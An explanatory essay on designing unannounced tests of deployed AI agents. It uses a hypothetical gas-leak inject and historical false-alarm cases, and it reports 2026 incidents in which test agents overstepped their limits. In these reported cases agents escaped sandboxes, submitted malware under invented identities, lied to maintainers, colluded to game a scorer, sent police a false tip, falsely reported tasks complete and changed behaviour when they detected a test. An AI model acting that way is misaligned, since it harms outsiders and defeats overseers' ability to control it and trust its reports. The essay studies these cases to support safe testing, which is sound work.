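# Running unannounced tests on deployed AI agents without triggering real emergency responses

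## What an unannounced test of a working AI agent is, and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can plan and take actions over many steps, unlike a simple chatbot, which only answers. It may read email, run commands, fill in forms or operate other software. A deployed agent works for real users, and its actions have real effects. In an unannounced test, or covert test, testers present such an agent with a realistic but false situation and watch what it does. Nobody tells the agent beforehand, and most of the staff around it usually do not know either.

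Security testers ran unannounced tests on people and networks long before they had AI agents to test. The usual definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes a covert test as one that upper management has fully approved but the IT staff do not know about. The secrecy lets testers see how secure the organisation is on an ordinary day, when administrators expect no test. NIST also acknowledges that covert tests cost more than announced ones, carry more risk and miss many weaknesses.

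### A forged gas leak

A company that runs a local gas network might use an AI agent that reads its shared maintenance inbox, answers routine mail, opens work orders, and can page the duty engineer, who is on call day and night. The company is the agent's operator. The provider is the firm that makes the underlying model and may monitor how customers use it.

The company is invented, but researchers have run a similar setup. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts and let twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. The agents replied to routine messages themselves and passed odd or suspicious ones to a human over a chat service. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. An agent that handles leak reports might make the same error.

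Now the testers send the inbox a forged email in which a resident of a block of flats reports a strong smell of gas in the stairwell and gives an address. Exercise planners call such a false message, file or event an inject. The agent should page the engineer at once and pass on the details correctly. It fails if it books an inspection for next week, or if it reports that it paged the engineer when it didn't.

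One forged email can test three different things, and testers need to choose before they decide whom to tell:

- The agent: whether it recognises an emergency and acts within its authority.
- The staff who supervise it: whether the engineer answers the page, checks the report and follows the procedure.
- The provider's safeguards, meaning the filters and monitoring that the provider runs around the model. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, rebuilt this layer for a long-running model after failures during internal use led it to pause that model. The new monitoring follows whole sequences of actions as well as single ones.

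The agent can pass a test that the operator fails, for example when the agent pages correctly but the engineer sleeps through the page. Testers who record only whether a crew set out will not know which of them failed. A plain leak report is also a poor test of the provider's safeguards, because nothing in it looks like misuse. To test those safeguards, the inject would have to contain something like a stranger's request to close all leak reports unread.

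*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) sets out the steps for a similar case, an assistant that sorts security alerts. The testers keep the alert, the escalation policy and the assistant's settings constant. They first run the alert without hostile text to confirm that the assistant rates it as severe and recommends escalation. Then they plant hostile text where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as a ticket comment or a log field, and run the alert again. They repeat this many times, because a model's output varies from run to run, and record the tool calls and the final state of the ticket along with the assistant's answer. For the gas inbox, the hostile version might be a leak report with an added line claiming that the engineer has already dealt with it. Repeating the test does little harm in a sealed copy of the system, but each repeat in the live inbox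 adds another false leak report.

### Why anyone would test an agent already at work

Providers test their models before release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses these tests to decide whether a model is ready and which safeguards should ship with it (*Building strong safety evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic adds that a safety claim is no more reliable than the test behind it.

OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives three reasons to doubt the soundness of pre-release tests: they cover too few situations, their prompts do not represent real use, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a further problem, specific to agents. Testers normally list the inputs a system will receive, but an agent fetches much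 of its input while it runs, and a language model can take fetched text as an instruction. No pre-release test contains this gas company's inbox, its escalation policy, or a note that a colleague left in the agent's memory last month.

Measurements support the doubt that tests show how agents behave in production. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in production. All six models did worse in the tests, which few people expected. This is reassuring about those models, but a score that is wrong in either direction gives an operator little help in predicting what an agent will do.

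Deployed agents rarely misbehave, but it does happen. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions of coding agents and found severe overstatement of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Zhang's method is an argument against covert testing because it uses only records of real work and deceives nobody, but it is suited to behaviour that comes up often. A gas company's inbox may receive a serious leak report with misleading details only once in several years, and the company would want to know how the agent will handle it before that happens.

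A stronger objection is that testers could use a copy of the agent. An agent tested in production really does call tools, send emails and write to its memory. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* therefore recommends testing a separate instance with its own memory, its own credentials and imitation versions of outside services. That advice seems right for most questions about the agent alone. However, a copy cannot show whether the engineer answers the pager at three in the morning, and its results hold for the real agent only as far as the two are alike. The case for covert live tests rests on the much smaller set of questions that other methods cannot answer.

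### Who knows

Secrecy comes in degrees, and testers can set it separately for each party. In the gas example a reasonable starting point looks like this:

| Party | In the example | Knows beforehand? | Effect of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Program that reads the inbox | No | Its behaviour may change |
| Supervising staff | Duty engineer, control room | Only if they are not under test | They can halt a false dispatch, but may act unnaturally |
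| Management | Director who approves the test | Yes | Someone has authority to stop it |
| Provider | Maker of the model | Yes, unless its safeguards are under test | It can tell the test from misuse |
| Responders | Fire service, police, regulator | Open to argument | They can ignore a false call, but might ignore a real one |
| Bystanders | Residents, contractors | Rarely | They avoid a fright, but word may spread |

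If only the agent is being tested, the engineer can know everything about the test, which removes much of the danger. A problem specific to AI agents remains, because people who know about a test write about it in calendars, chat messages and email, and an agent with access to those systems may read it.

When staff must not know about a test, someone else has to keep them from starting a real emergency response. NIST describes a trusted third party who makes sure the organisation checks whether an attack is part of a test before responding to it. Exercise planners have expanded this role into a control team that watches the test and can stop it.

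### How a false leak could reach a real responder

A responder is anyone who acts on an alarm, such as the fire service, police, a hospital, a security team or a regulator. An escalation path is a route by which the inject can reach a responder, and the forged leak has at least five of them.

An agent that can send email may alert people other than the engineer the testers expect it to page. It can write to anyone whose address it finds, and the company's emergency procedure probably lists the fire service. In July 2026, during a test in which it had to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and no investigator received it. Anthropic's instructions had barred the model from logging in, making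 purchases and doing several other things, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of forbidden actions leaves the agent free to take any action its author didn't think of. Agents are also gaining more places to send reports. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) covers a hotline to which agents can report one another.

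The false leak can also stay in the agent's memory after the test ends. If nobody removes the entry, the agent may tell a contractor the following week that the building has a history of leaks.

**Alarmed staff.** The engineer reads the page and sends a crew, and may also shut off the supply or call the fire service, all without anyone making a mistake. Many safety tests look for misbehaviour, so a good agent does nothing dramatic. In this test the right response is to raise the alarm, so the better the agent and the staff perform, the more likely the test is to set off a real emergency response.

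If the AI provider monitors sequences of actions for misuse, it may mistake the test for an attempt to interfere with a gas network. It could then alert the authorities or suspend the account, which would stop the agent from handling real leak reports. The plain resident's email is unlikely to cause this, but the version with the hostile line might.

**Third parties who see the inject.** The agent may copy its reply to the building's landlord, or open a work order in a system that a contractor's crew also reads. Some third parties are automated systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a model under test uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to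 scan them for malware, so the test spread there without anyone being fooled.

Gas companies must report certain incidents to the authorities within a fixed time. US federal pipeline rules, for example, allow one hour from the confirmed discovery of a reportable incident. A forged email does not confirm an incident, so strictly it should not trigger this duty. But staff who know the hour may have started have good reason to report early, and the company then has to withdraw the report.

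### Three failures, and why they pull against each other

An unannounced test can go wrong by causing a real incident. For example, a crew might be sent to a leak that doesn't exist while a real one across town goes unattended, or a block of flats might lose its heating for a night.

Such a test can also damage trust, even when no one is harmed. The Philadelphia tip did not divert any detectives, but the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny, they called the delay "unacceptable" and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve grieving families. At the gas company, a loss of trust could itself be a safety problem, because an engineer woken by the agent for a leak that management invented may respond more slowly to the next report.

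An unannounced test can also go wrong if the agent recognises it and changes its behaviour, because the result then shows little beyond how the agent behaves in tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. An agent that was highly aware but fully invariant would not distort the results, but current models are not fully invariant. Anthropic's reviewers, who inspected the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated audits, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that this figure gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, and without those it is hard to know how far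 to discount a good result.

A live test has the advantage of a real environment, in this case the agent's inbox. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two kinds of clues that can tip off an agent that it is being tested: those in the environment, such as an unconvincing user, and those in the task itself. The task in a live test may still look suspicious, but a true leak report would look just as suspicious, so the agent's doubts should affect both alike, as long as false leak reports do not greatly outnumber true ones.

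Labelling the test is the obvious way to prevent a real incident. If the forged email includes the words "EXERCISE: gas leak response", any firefighter, contractor or landlord who receives it can stand down. But the agent also reads those words, so the test is no longer unannounced.

How much this matters depends on the label and the model. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, announcing a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 then took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57%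 to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. The two findings may not conflict, since the added line hints at the test's purpose as well as announcing it, and the models differ. Together they present a problem for the gas company, because a useful label for responders includes what the exercise is about, and that kind of information affected the agents in OpenAI's experiment.

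Other fixes have similar drawbacks. A more convincing email is harder for the agent to recognise as a test, but it is also more likely to get a crew sent out. Telling the engineers afterwards is decent and probably limits the damage to trust, but it also teaches them that some leak reports are fake. Testers can try to make the label visible to responders but not to the agent, for example by adding it to the agent's messages after the agent sends them. This protects anyone who receives those messages, but not the landlord whom the engineer telephones.

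## Case reports: drills and test signals that were taken for the real thing

Armies, emergency services, hospitals and security firms have staged false emergencies for decades. Occasionally a test has set off the real response it was meant to rehearse, and in several cases investigators later worked out how. These cases show how a false alarm spreads through phones, alarm systems, police forces and neighbours, which could also spread one that starts in the gas company's inbox. None of the tests involved an AI agent, so they are not evidence of how an agent would behave. The important details in each case are what was false, who knew it, which safeguard failed, how long the people who believed the alarm took to learn the truth, and what changed afterwards.

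### Test data on a live warning system

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that warns both countries of missile attack, reported a mass raid. Someone had mistakenly fed a test scenario into the computers that were doing the live warning. Senior officers held a threat assessment conference and compared the warning with data from radars and satellites, which had detected no missiles. The alarm ended within minutes. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later investigated. Its report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), said that false warnings in this period had "nearly caused an international crisis".

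NORAD had been testing software on the machines it relied on for warning, so a single mistake could turn a test into a false alert. It spent $16 million on a separate test facility that worked like the live system, and moved its testing there. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur.

Seven months later, test messages caused another false alarm. NORAD checked its lines to other command posts by sending them messages in the format of a missile warning, normally with zeros for the number of attacking missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty component began replacing the zeros with other numbers, and the command posts received warnings of a mass attack. The same component caused another false alarm three days later. NORAD then replaced these line checks with standard test messages that did not resemble a warning. It also added software to check that each outgoing message matched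 its input, a display that showed its own staff what the other posts were receiving, and a rule that its commander must release every outgoing warning.

A separate test facility would not have prevented the June alarms, because a line check has to travel over the real line. When a test must run on a live system, testers can format the test message so that no single fault could turn it into an alarm. A covert test of an AI agent deliberately gives up that protection, because the forged leak report has to look exactly like a real one. It therefore needs another safeguard, such as people who watch the test and can stop it.

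Two of the five NORAD threat assessment conferences that GAO listed from October 1979 to June 1980 had nothing to do with test data or faulty parts. One followed a radar's misreading of a rocket body that was falling out of orbit, and the other followed a Soviet training launch that at first seemed to be heading for the United States. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events were still occurring about four years later. People who receive alarms therefore have to deal with some false ones even without tests, and each test adds to that load.

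On 12 January 2020, forty years after the NORAD alarms, the emergency operations centre in Ontario, Canada, made much the same mistake. According to the Government of Ontario, the centre tested its alert system twice a day, and that morning it sent a test message about an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station over the live system. It took 108 minutes to send a second alert saying that the first was an error.

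### A drill with two labels

The best-documented case is the false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. The state's emergency management agency had been practising for a missile attack for months. James Wiley, a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, described the drill to the commissioners in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (2018). It began with a mock call from the US military's Pacific Command and ended with a test message to a federal computer gateway. The agency often ran it without warning the officers who send alerts.

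The midnight shift ran the drill once without trouble. Its supervisor then decided to run it again at the eight o'clock shift change, because responding well would be harder then. He told the incoming supervisor, who thought the drill was for the officers going off duty and so was not in the room to oversee the ones coming on.

The mock call was a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but otherwise used the wording of a real alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later said he heard that sentence and missed the rest. He chose the live alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together. The software then displayed the same confirmation prompt it used for tests, and he clicked yes.

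The agency's checklist made this mistake easier to make. The state's investigator, retired general Bruce Oliveira, reprinted it in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (2018), with a note beside each step on how to perform it in the drill. According to his report, officers only pretended to sound the sirens, call the counties and close the steel doors, but the note beside the step for activating the emergency alert system read "Actual". The officer was supposed to use the real software and pick the harmless option. An AI agent in a covert live test is in a similar position, because it holds its working credentials while it handles a false event.

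The two investigations disagree about whether the supervisor followed the agency's script. Wiley told the commissioners that the supervisor's recording departed from the agency's established procedure. Oliveira wrote that the supervisor had recorded the script in the checklist manual, and recommended removing "this is not a drill" from the practice version. If Oliveira is right, the contradictory wording came from the agency's own manual. The FCC's final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, said the primary human error was a "failure to hear and/or properly understand the ...". That seems harsh on someone who had received two contradictory instructions. The FCC also advised agencies to stop using "this is not a drill" in drills, as the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills*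 (2018) reported.

It is also unclear whether the officer sent the alert in earnest or clicked the wrong item during a drill. He refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said that investigators could not fully judge which had happened. Oliveira reported that colleagues had worried about the officer's work for over ten years and that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. His agency dismissed him. The other officers in the room all understood that this was an exercise, but that was not enough because one person could send an alert alone. Any of them could have stopped it if the system had required a second person's approval. Nicole McGinnis, a senior FCC official, told a Senate committee that a second sign-off "would have prevented the false alert" (McGinnis, 2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*).

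Nobody further along could have caught the error either. McGinnis explained that broadcasters and phone companies have no discretion to question an alert, and most of them passed it on within seconds. The correction was much slower:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The midnight supervisor plays the recording |
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert is real |
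| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission, which sends no all-clear |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on social media that there is no threat |
| 8:30 | Staff telephone the federal emergency agency about sending a correction |
| 8:45 | A correction reaches phones, televisions and radios |

The agency knew of the mistake after one minute but took another 37 minutes to tell the public through the channel that had carried the alarm. It had no prepared message for a false alert. Oliveira found that its planners had already noticed the checklist lacked an all-clear, and that staff wrongly believed they had to consult the federal agency before sending a correction. Calls jammed the phone lines, so some people trying to check the alert could not get through.

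Afterwards the agency required two officers to validate every alert and test, wrote a correction template, and asked its software supplier to separate the test and live screens more clearly. It also required that supervisors know of every drill in advance, though a drill can still surprise the officers under test. Wiley also criticised the number of no-notice drills, saying that other agencies normally schedule their drills and reserve surprise for special circumstances. The frequency of the drills probably added to the risk, but the surprise did less damage than the missing supervisor and the single click.

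### Neighbours whom nobody told

In Hawaii the public received the alarm because an officer sent it, but outsiders can also draw their own conclusions from a test they happen to observe. In November 1983 NATO ran Able Archer 83, a command exercise that ended with a simulated release of nuclear weapons. The participants knew it was an exercise. Soviet intelligence was watching at a time of unusual tension, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness.

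Historians still disagree about how dangerous this was. A secret review for the US president in 1990 concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Nate Jones, who published many of the documents, takes the danger seriously. Simon Miles, who worked with Soviet-bloc archives, argues that the exercise caused no real war scare among Soviet leaders. The case is weak evidence that an exercise almost started a war, but better evidence that outsiders may take real precautions in response to one.

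In January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the crews of the Russian early-warning radars. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket's path showed that it was harmless. Analysts dispute how serious this alarm was, too. Notifying an organisation does not prevent a false alarm if the message never reaches the people who handle the signal. The gas company could inform the fire service's headquarters of its test and still reach a dispatcher who had not heard about it.

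On 21 December 2022, the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children in Michigan, staged a drill in which two members of staff played intruders. The organisers did not try to notify the police. According to ClickOnDetroit's *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* (2024), neither the patients nor most of the staff knew about the drill. People inside the building made panicked emergency calls, and four police agencies responded without knowing that there were no real gunmen.

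The hospital could not control this escalation path, because anyone inside with a phone could use it. The drill frightened children who were already ill, and it drew police who expected a gunman, but the intruders were two employees playing a role. Campus Safety's *Michigan to Pay $13 Million Settlement* (2024) reports that the state agreed to pay 50 patients and 90 employees $13 million, an average of about $93,000 each before legal costs. Telling the four police agencies in advance would have removed the risk of an armed response without revealing the drill to staff, though it would not have spared the patients.

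The people being tested can also spread a false message to outsiders. In 2014 a US Army commander ran a phishing test on a small group of employees, sending them a fake email that warned of a breach and urged them to log in to their federal pension accounts. Some of them forwarded the warning to help others, and it spread to thousands of people in several government departments. Worried callers contacted the pension plan, and officials needed nearly three weeks to trace the email to the Army. The commander had not told the plan's administrators about the test, although the email used their name. The same thing could happen with the forged gas leak if the agent or the engineer warned the neighbouring buildings.

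### Test material that nobody collected

On 2 January 2010, Slovak border police tested a sniffer dog by hiding two portions of plastic explosive in the luggage of a man flying home from Poprad to Dublin, without telling him. The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, which relies largely on the Slovak interior ministry's account, reports that the dog found the explosive and its handler removed one portion, but he was then called away to another job and forgot the rest. About 90 grams went on to Dublin, where nobody screened incoming bags, according to Newsday's *Slovak man takes hidden explosive on Dublin flight*.

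The police noticed the mistake almost at once. The ministry said they reached the pilot before take-off, and that he decided the material posed no danger and took off. The airport in Poprad also sent a telex to Dublin, but it went to the airline's baggage handlers instead of the airport authority, and the handlers said nothing in it suggested an emergency. On Monday evening Slovak officials phoned the passenger, who looked in his bag and confirmed that the explosive was there, though Newsday reported that he learned of it only when the police arrived. The Slovak police did not phone the airport authority until Tuesday morning, nearly three days after the flight.

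Irish police then raided the man's flat, arrested him under an anti-terrorism law and cleared the surrounding buildings. They released him that afternoon. The Slovak ministry criticised the Irish police in a statement reported in The Irish Times' *Slovakia criticises gardaí over arrest*, maintaining that the call had fully explained the man's innocence. The police answered that they could not be sure the call came from a genuine Slovak official. That seems fair, since a real explosives smuggler would also want the police to believe that the explosives came from a forgotten exercise. Before a test starts, testers have to arrange a way to prove who sent any message calling off an alarm.

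The diplomatic follow-up took longer than the police work. The minister responsible for aviation security told Ireland's parliament that his department had raised the incident with a European Union committee (Oireachtas, 2010). Slovakia apologised several times and blamed the handler for a "silly and unprofessional" mistake. But the exercise didn't require anyone to count the explosives before the aircraft left, so its safety depended on one man's memory. By February Slovakia had changed the exercise itself, banning the use of real explosive in travellers' luggage while continuing the dog training (The Slovak Spectator, 2010).

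Counting test items after an exercise helps only if the count is accurate. In May 2016, staff at Old Trafford, Manchester United's football ground, found what looked like a bomb in a toilet shortly before a match. Police evacuated the stadium, and army specialists blew the object up. It was a dummy that a private security firm had left behind after a dog-training exercise a few days earlier. The firm's contractor had signed a record stating that he had recovered all the dummies. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied made the same kind of error when they reported unfinished tasks as complete. An agent's own report that it has deleted the false leak is therefore poor evidence, and someone has to inspect its memory and work orders directly after a covert test.

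Test material can cause harm even when no exercise has gone wrong. In 2014 several American clinics received bags of simulated saline, a non-sterile fluid made for training nurses, and put it into patients' veins. More than forty patients received it, many fell ill with fever and chills, and one died, although investigators could not establish that the fluid caused the death. The bags looked much like the real product and had come through ordinary medical distributors. Any material realistic enough for training can be used by mistake, including a forged leak report left in a shared inbox.

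### Permission that others did not accept

Two security testers were jailed in Iowa in September 2019, even though the responders, unlike those in the earlier cases, had information about the test. The state's court system had hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences, and Coalfire employees Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn entered several court buildings at night. They carried a letter of authorisation listing officials who could confirm it.

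The letter worked at first. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), a trooper met the two men at the state's Judicial Branch Building, checked their authorisation and let the test go on. At the Dallas County courthouse they set off an alarm and waited for the police. The deputies who came also checked the letter and, by the testers' account, said they were free to go. Then the sheriff arrived and had them arrested.

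The sheriff had some grounds for doubt. Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that one of the officials named in the letter did not answer the phone, and another said he did not believe the men had permission to physically enter buildings. The letter forbade them to force doors, and the sheriff thought they had violated it by using a tool on the front door. He also accused them of trying to disable the alarm, which Coalfire denies.

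Court administrators later said that they had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to records, not "forced entry into a building", although the Associated Press noted that the contract seemed to outline plans for break-ins. An outside law firm that examined the affair for the court system found the contract ambiguous and the supervision poor, the Associated Press (2019) reported, but thought the greatest problem was that nobody had considered the counties, which provide the security for their own courthouses. The state had issued the letter, but the sheriff answered to the county, and it was not even clear that the state had authority over the parts of the building outside the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

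Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. The county settled the testers' lawsuit for $600,000 in January 2026, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. Long before the settlement, the state's chief justice had banned testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them after hours. He also required administrators to consult local officials and have a lawyer review each contract. De Mercurio and Wynn object that these limits ended the only kind of test that had exposed the weaknesses. They have an interest in saying so, since they now run a company that sells such tests, but one badly arranged test did lead the authorities to forbid a whole method.

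A dispute over authority can also arise inside one political party. In August 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that someone had built a copy of the login page for its voter database, apparently to steal passwords. Within about a day, the committee learned that the page was a phishing test for the party's Michigan branch, which had not asked it for permission. The security staff who raised the alarm had done their job well. Anthropic or OpenAI could likewise mistake a test for a real attack if a customer tested an agent by staging an attack through the provider's systems and told only its own managers.

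### The causes compared

Five causes recur in these cases, and a case usually has more than one. Choosing the main cause is a matter of judgement, and the Hawaii case could reasonably go in a different row.

| Cause | Main failure in | Contributed in |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and real alarms share a channel | NORAD 1979, Ontario 2020 | NORAD 1980, Hawaii, simulated saline |
| The label is ambiguous or the test resembles the real thing | NORAD 1980, Hawaii, simulated saline | Army email, Old Trafford |
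| Neighbours do not know | Able Archer 83, Norwegian rocket, Army email, Hawthorn Center | Dublin, Iowa |
| Test material stays behind | Dublin, Old Trafford | Army email |
| Others dispute the tester's authority | Iowa, Democratic National Committee | Hawaii |

Hawaii is in the last row because the drill took place during a shift change, and Oliveira found that staff were unsure who was in charge at the time.

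The need for secrecy does not excuse several of these failures. The Michigan police, the Irish police and the pension plan's administrators were not being tested, so the testers could have told them and still surprised the people whose behaviour they wanted to see. The Iowa case is harder, because if the testers wanted to know how the county would respond to an alarm, a full warning to the sheriff's office would have spoiled that part of the test. Even so, they could have told the sheriff but not the deputies on duty. This suggests that the gas company should tell the fire service by default, unless the fire service's own response is being tested.

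Channels and labels are harder to fix in a covert live test. NORAD could move its software tests to another building and redesign its line checks, and Hawaii could separate its test and live screens. A forged leak report has to arrive unlabelled in the working inbox, so two of the five protections are largely unavailable and the test has to rely more on the other three. Hawaii's rule that a second person must approve an alert still works fairly well in a covert test. The company could require the duty engineer to confirm any message from the agent to the fire service, if the delay would be acceptable in a real leak.

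In both Hawaii and Dublin, the people running the exercise discovered the error within minutes. Most of the delay in correcting it came afterwards, while they looked for the right channel, wording or recipient. A correction written in advance, with the phone numbers of the people who would need it, would probably have shortened that delay, whereas watching the test closely would not have.

### The tests that ended quietly

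Case reports are a poor guide to how often covert tests go wrong, because investigators and journalists tend to write about the test that closed a stadium, not the one that ended with a short debriefing. In Iowa, officials discovered only after the arrests that the same men had already been inside the Polk County courthouse. If the alarm in Dallas County had not gone off, the public might never have heard of any of the Iowa tests.

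A few sources mention how often similar tests took place. The Slovak minister said that testing the sniffer dogs was standard procedure on every flight, sometimes with real explosive. Coalfire's chief executive said the company had done similar work hundreds of times around the world, including once for the same Iowa court system three years earlier. Ontario runs two tests a day, or more than 700 a year. These figures suggest that most such tests end without an incident, but some come from people defending their own practice, and none includes a count of smaller mishaps.

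The Hawaii case comes closest to providing a failure rate. Oliveira found records of 26 successful practice runs of the missile checklist before the false alert, which gives one failure in 27, or about 4%. With so few runs, a standard 95% confidence interval stretches from about 0.1% to 19%. The true uncertainty is wider, because the agency's training records were too thin to establish exactly how often its staff had practised, and different shifts ran the drill in different ways. The estimate is also biased upward, because Hawaii's drills were counted only after one failed, and no investigator counted the drills at agencies where all of them went well.

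The 26 runs also differed in how they were planned and reviewed. In December the agency's planning branch had helped run three no-notice exercises with a written plan and a formal review, and none of these caused a false alert. The shifts were meanwhile running their own drills without those controls, and one of these caused the false alert. Three runs are far too few to show that the planning made the difference. An all-clear message would have shortened the correction time in January, but the formal review did not flag that it was missing.

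## Case reports and experiments: AI agents that acted on the outside world during tests

AI agents have now caused similar accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents had attacked real people or organisations during a test.

These were capability tests, which measure how much a model can do. The testers gave an agent a computer security problem, such as breaking into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. They switched off safeguards used in the public versions of the models because these would have blocked the exercise. The tests differed from covert tests of deployed agents because the agents were told to attack something and generally knew that it was an exercise. The incidents therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an agent that answers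 a gas company's mail would do harm during a test, but they do show how agents behave when part of a scene is false and their tools are real, as in a covert live test.

### Three days on the open internet

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, intended to compare a new practice network with an older one. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

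Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates are less reliable than they appear because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

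In the most serious run, the agent searched the internet for material related to its task and settled on a public software project. A diagram from the institute's technical report, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces, indicates that the agent probably mistook the project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code, invented people to vouch for it and wrote to the project's maintainers under false names. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and had one of its invented reviewers agree. A maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

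This activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Unlike Hawaii's emergency agency, UK AISI could stop everything at once, but nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and agents had been acting outside the exercise for up to three days before the alert.

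UK AISI names several causes. The agents were persistent and the task was hard. Mistakes in some prompts led agents to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. These mistakes cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models improved. It had also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the need for such an instruction had not been clear with earlier models.

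The institute now expects testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer controls on what an agent can reach, real-time monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It also worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled safeguards. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute took a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That explains an attack on a computer well, but it is a weaker explanation of why an agent would invent colleagues to wear down a volunteer who has no part in the exercise.

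### Tests that should have been sealed

In July, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

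Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had at first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents gained nothing by this, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade.

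The three investigators describe the review's limits in detail. OpenAI defined the period they could examine, and they spent six days on its premises. They could not question the main model involved. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for much of the reading, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

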